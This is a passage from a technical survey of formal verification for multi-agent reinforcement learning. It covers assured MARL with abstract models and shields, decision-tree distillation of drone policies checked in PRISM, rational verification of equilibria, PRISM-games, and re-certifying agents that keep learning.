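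The main obstacle, as with central shields, is the number of joint states. The two cars have only 16, but ten would have about a million and twenty about a trillion. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) report in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* that a game in which agents collect flags has about 15,000 states with one agent and 820 million with three. The number would grow even faster if the agents did not share the same six flags.

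### Simplifying the problem before learning

One remedy is to check a much smaller model first, then let the agents learn only within what the check allows. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, call this assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their example is a pair of robots that patrol a nuclear power plant, and the method has three stages:

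1. Engineers write an abstract model that keeps only what matters for the requirements. Its states record which room each robot is in and how often the robots have visited each room. It leaves out the robots' exact paths and assumes the worst case for battery use.
2. PRISM looks for a policy in this model that meets every requirement. The robots must visit all the rooms three times with a probability of at least 80%, keep enough charge in their batteries, and keep the total risk of radiation damage at or below 0.20.
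3. The robots learn their detailed behaviour in a realistic simulator, within the limits of that policy.

The radiation limit shows how the check affects behaviour. Each visit to the contaminated room carries a risk of 0.03 through one hallway and 0.07 through the other. Three visits through the second hallway would add up to 0.21 and break the limit, while three through the first would add up to only 0.09.

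Riley and colleagues wrote their abstract model by hand and warn that the guarantees may fail if the model does not capture the problem. El Mqirmi and colleagues instead generate the model automatically and prove which properties carry over to the detailed game. Their proof requires every state of the detailed game to have a counterpart in the abstract game with the same labels, such as "agent 2 caught". From matching states, the agents must be able to reach matching groups of states with the same probabilities, but they may take a different number of steps. "Each car eventually gets across" could therefore carry over, but properties with a step limit, such as "each car gets across within ten steps", do not.

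In the flag game, an agent's chance of being caught by the cameras depends on how openly it moves. El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 abstract joint policies, and Storm found only one that met every requirement. Under that policy, agent 2 had a 29.7% chance of being caught if the agents always moved in full view of the cameras, just below the limit of 30%. After learning, the cameras caught agent 2 in only 11.8% of test runs.

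A shield kept the agents within the abstract policy during training. Agents trained without the shield, with only a penalty for departing from the policy, reached a forbidden state in 61% of training episodes.

### Turning networks into decision trees

If a trained agent's policy is a neural network, a model checker can query the network for its action in every reachable state. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) say in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* that existing tools that do this handle only one agent. They replaced each agent's network with a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the nearest target is closer than a certain distance.

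Their drones moved on a 20 × 20 grid to capture three targets and could send one another any of 128 messages. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions by the trained networks and fitted a decision tree to each drone's decisions. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 tests and chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of new cases. This accuracy depended on 50 hand-designed features. Trees that used only the networks' raw inputs matched the networks in 78.2% of cases.

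A program then translated the trees into PRISM models. Even with trees, a model of all the drones together would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked them in pairs. Every collision involves at least one pair, so

chance of any collision ≤ sum of the collision chances of all pairs.

For three drones, it was also possible to check the full model, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding up the three pairs. For five drones, the sum over pairs was 0.3%, within the limit of 1%. The five-drone team also met the other four safety requirements and 11 of 13 requirements on progress and cooperation.

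The number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so if each pair has a 0.03% chance of colliding, the sum is 1.35%, and the team fails the check although every pair is far below the limit. It fails mainly because a larger team with the same risk per pair is more likely to have a collision. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the failure to the caution built into the sum, but if the pairs' collisions were independent, the true chance would still be 1.34%.

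The inequality always holds, but its inputs are estimates. The model used to check each pair of drones treats the others as random processes, based on 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. They state that the total would still be well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to their estimate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%, more than twice the limit.

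### What the check of a tree leaves out

PRISM checks the tree, while the drones fly with the network. The two disagree in 2.1% of cases, or about four times per drone in an episode of 200 steps, and a single different move can cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal prove that

collision chance of the network ≤ collision chance of the tree + H × ε,

where H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. Here H × ε = 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing.

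Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks in simulation for 10,000 episodes with five random seeds. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. The trees matched the networks less closely on performance. The networks captured all three targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with 43.8% in the tree model.

The evidence for the networks is therefore statistical. Even without the trees, the simulations would support the same conclusion about collisions. The trees are still useful because engineers can read them and repeat the check for different starting positions without building new ones. The published results assume that drones start at random positions, and a team that takes off in a tight cluster may be less safe.

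An operator could also use the trees themselves to fly the drones, so that the policy in use is the one in the model. This would lower mission success by about four percentage points, and the certificate would still depend on the estimated behaviour of the other drones.

### Rational verification

Sometimes the agents' policies are unknown, for example because other companies own them or because the agents haven't learned yet. Rational verification checks what would happen if the agents' strategies formed an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies whether at least one Nash equilibrium satisfies a given property. The tool EVE, described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check this and also whether every equilibrium satisfies the property.

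For the crossing game and the property "no crash", the answers depend on which strategies the cars may use.

| Strategies allowed | Does some equilibrium avoid crashes? | Do all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| One round, without randomising | Yes | Yes |
| One round, with randomising | Yes | No, the mixed equilibrium crashes in 1/9 of rounds |
| Endless rounds, with memory but without randomising | Yes | No, some equilibria crash in 2/3 of rounds |

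The last row is surprising because the one-round game's only equilibria without randomising are the two crash-free ones. Suppose the cars crash twice, both yield once and repeat this forever, so each averages 2 per round. If either car departs from the schedule, the other chooses Go in every later round. The car that departed can then earn at most 2 per round, so it gains nothing in the long run. The threat is credible because (Go, Yield) is an equilibrium of the one-round game.

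Gutierrez and colleagues model strategies as deterministic machines with memory, as in the last row. A check using their definitions would therefore miss the mixed equilibrium but find equilibria sustained by threats.

Showing that some equilibrium satisfies the property is weak evidence of safety, since the agents may end up at another one. It is more useful to a designer who can steer the agents toward that equilibrium, for example with a right-of-way rule. If every equilibrium satisfies the property, the designer does not need to know which one the agents will reach, but the guarantee applies only if they reach one.

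A designer who controls one of the agents can ask whether a property holds for every rational response to that agent's strategy, a narrower question that *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) considers. In one round of the crossing game, if car A always goes, B's only best reply is to yield, so there is no crash. If A goes a third of the time, B does equally well by going or yielding, so a crash is possible.

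### The cost of checking equilibria

Rational verification is much harder than ordinary model checking. With goals and properties in linear temporal logic, it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows roughly as 2^(2^n) with the size n of the problem, which is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. Ordinary model checking in the same logic needs only polynomial memory. If the agents see only part of the state, no algorithm can solve every case of rational verification.

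Gutierrez and colleagues show that the check takes much less time for a simpler class of goals called GR(1). Such a goal has the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then those conditions keep recurring", for example "if the road keeps clearing, car A keeps getting across". If both the goals and the property have this form, the check takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. "No crash" has this form if the state records whether a crash has ever happened.

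Because these goals are either met or missed, the algorithm can look for a path through the states instead of searching through all possible strategies. The path must satisfy the requirement and give no agent a reason to deviate. An agent that meets its goal has no such reason. If an agent misses its goal, the others must be able to join forces to stop it from meeting that goal, at whatever step it deviates.

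### Equilibria in PRISM-games

PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes equilibria in games where agents act at the same time and chance affects the next state. According to *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020), EVE and several similar tools cannot handle chance events. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) first added support in PRISM-games for equilibria between two groups of agents, and *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extended it to any number of groups.

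Each group has its own objective, such as a high probability of reaching a goal. With a time limit, the tool works back from the last step, much like the earlier method for known Markov games, and chooses the best equilibrium in each state. Without a time limit, it repeats the calculation until the values converge. The resulting strategies form an equilibrium from every state, not only from the start.

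"Best" originally meant the highest total payoff, so an engineer who asked for the best Nash equilibrium at the crossing would receive the mixed one, which is the only one that leads to crashes.

*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added correlated equilibria, which would solve this problem at the crossing. In the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, only A is told to go in a quarter of rounds, only B is told to go in another quarter, and both are told to yield in the rest. Each car earns 5.25 per round on average, and they never crash.

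They also added a fairness criterion, which minimises the difference between the agents' payoffs. In their example, three cars meet at an intersection, and the middle car's path crosses the paths of the other two. A car gets 5 for proceeding safely and −5 for yielding, but each gets −10 if all yield, and crashes give payoffs of −100 or −1,000. At the fairest Nash equilibrium, the cars nearly always yield, each earns between −9.3 and −9.9, and two of them still crash in about one round in 500. At the fairest correlated equilibrium, a shared coin flip determines whether the middle car or the other two proceed. Each car averages 0, and none crash.

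Correlated equilibria are also faster to compute. For random games with three agents and four actions each, finding the best Nash equilibrium took up to 598 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the best correlated equilibrium. With eight agents and two actions each, the Nash calculation exceeded the 30-minute limit, while the correlated one took 0.3 seconds. In a model of four devices sharing a radio channel, with about 69,000 states, the Nash calculation took 17 minutes and the correlated one took one minute.

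PRISM-games returns one optimal equilibrium, so it can't show that every equilibrium is safe. For objectives without a time limit, it also assumes that the outcome is eventually decided whatever the agents do. "Each car eventually gets across" breaks this assumption, because both cars could yield forever. Adding a time limit would solve this.

### Learning first and testing afterwards

PRISM-games needs an explicit model with all the transition probabilities. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, do without one. Their agents learn by trial and error, and the researchers then test the result:

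1. A program turns each agent's temporal goal into a small automaton that tracks progress during an episode. The agent earns 1 if it has met the goal at the end and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of success.
2. The agents learn at the same time with standard methods.
3. The researchers fix the policies, run new episodes and calculate a confidence interval for each agent's probability of success.
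4. To look for profitable deviations, they let one agent at a time continue training while the others keep their policies.

The intervals hold no matter how the agents learned, provided the new episodes are independent. With n episodes and a permitted chance of error δ, the margin on either side is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

That is accurate enough to show that the agents reach a goal at least 80% of the time, but too coarse to bound the rate of rare accidents. Certifying a crash rate of at most 1% with this formula takes about 18,400 episodes, even if none contains a crash. A method designed for rare events would need only about 300 crash-free episodes, but would still need about three million to certify a rate of at most one in a million.

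The search for deviations gives weaker evidence. The policies are not an equilibrium if extra training raises an agent's success rate by more than chance could explain, but failing to find such a gain is inconclusive because a longer search or another training method might still find one. Adalat and colleagues therefore do not claim to certify an equilibrium. The gains they found, summed across all the agents, were less than 0.05 in seven of eight test games and 0.206 in the eighth, where agents harvest apples from a shared orchard.

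Most of the learning methods in the study have no general proof of convergence. For one method, Nash-Q, Adalat and colleagues prove that the strategies approach an equilibrium under certain conditions. One condition is that small errors in the estimated payoffs do not make the method switch to an equilibrium with very different payoffs. Nash-Q solves a one-round game at every update. It finished in only one of the eight games and exceeded the 96-hour limit in the other seven.

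Reaching an equilibrium also does not ensure that an agent meets its target. In one pursuit game, a guard had to catch an intruder at least 30% of the time, but a calculation showed that a skilful intruder can hold the guard to 13%. In any pair of strategies where neither player can improve its chance of success by more than 5 percentage points by deviating, the guard succeeds at most 18% of the time, so more training towards such a pair cannot bring the guard to its target.

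### Agents that are not at an equilibrium

The central objection to rational verification is that its results about equilibria don't apply to learning agents until they reach one, which may never happen. The cars at the crossing can crash hundreds of times before reaching a crash-free equilibrium, and agents in Shapley's game may never converge.

Getting close to an equilibrium may not be enough either. Suppose car A always goes. In the exact equilibrium, car B always yields and the cars never crash. If B instead goes with probability q, it loses an average of 2q per round. If we accept any profile in which no car can gain more than 0.05 per round by changing only its own strategy, B can go in up to 2.5% of rounds, and the cars crash in each of them.

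One reply is to check the agents' actual policies as well, since the Markov chain method does not require the agents to be rational. Another is to use an equilibrium check as an early test of the design. If even the best equilibrium breaks the requirement, as in the pursuit game, the designer has to change the rewards or the rules.

### Agents that go on learning

A certificate for a joint policy covers only that policy, so an update by any one agent can invalidate it for all of them. If car A goes 99% of the time and car B goes 1% of the time, they meet a limit of 1% on the chance of a crash per encounter. If B then learns to go 2% of the time, the chance of a crash doubles to about 2%, although A has not changed.

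One option is to check the joint policy again after every update. The agents can keep using their last approved policies while they learn in the background, and switch only after the new joint policy passes. This preserves the certificate, but someone has to coordinate all the agents' updates, which is feasible for one firm's warehouse robots but difficult for cars from competing manufacturers.

Model checking can also be slow. PRISM took 52 minutes for Farooq and Iqbal's five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, which is too slow to approve hourly updates for the larger team. Each new set of networks would also need new trees before PRISM could check it.

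Another option is to limit how much the policies may change between checks. The bound that failed for the drones' trees also applies to policy updates, with ε as the share of steps in which the new joint policy acts differently from the old one. If the old policy has a 0.3% chance of a collision over 200 steps, ε can be at most 0.0035%, or about one step in 29,000, to keep the new policy's chance below 1%. The drones could learn very little between checks under this limit.

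Engineers can do better by checking a range of policies at once. If B's probability of going is at most 1% in every step, the chance of a crash per encounter is at most 1%, whatever probability A uses. Interval Markov chains extend this idea to larger systems by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Farooq and Iqbal suggest using them to allow for errors in their model of the other drones. They estimate that this would raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8% and take two to three times as long.

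This check requires a reason to believe that learning will stay within the range, such as a proof that the range is a trapping region. Alternatively, a component can enforce the range, just as a shield enforces limits computed from a similar model. Assured multi-agent reinforcement learning takes this approach, since its certificate covers every detailed policy that stays within the abstract one. El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off after training in their tests, but agents that continued to learn would need it back on.

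The limits may become outdated if the environment changes, so *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2023) adds a procedure that monitors the system while it runs and adapts the constraints to such changes.
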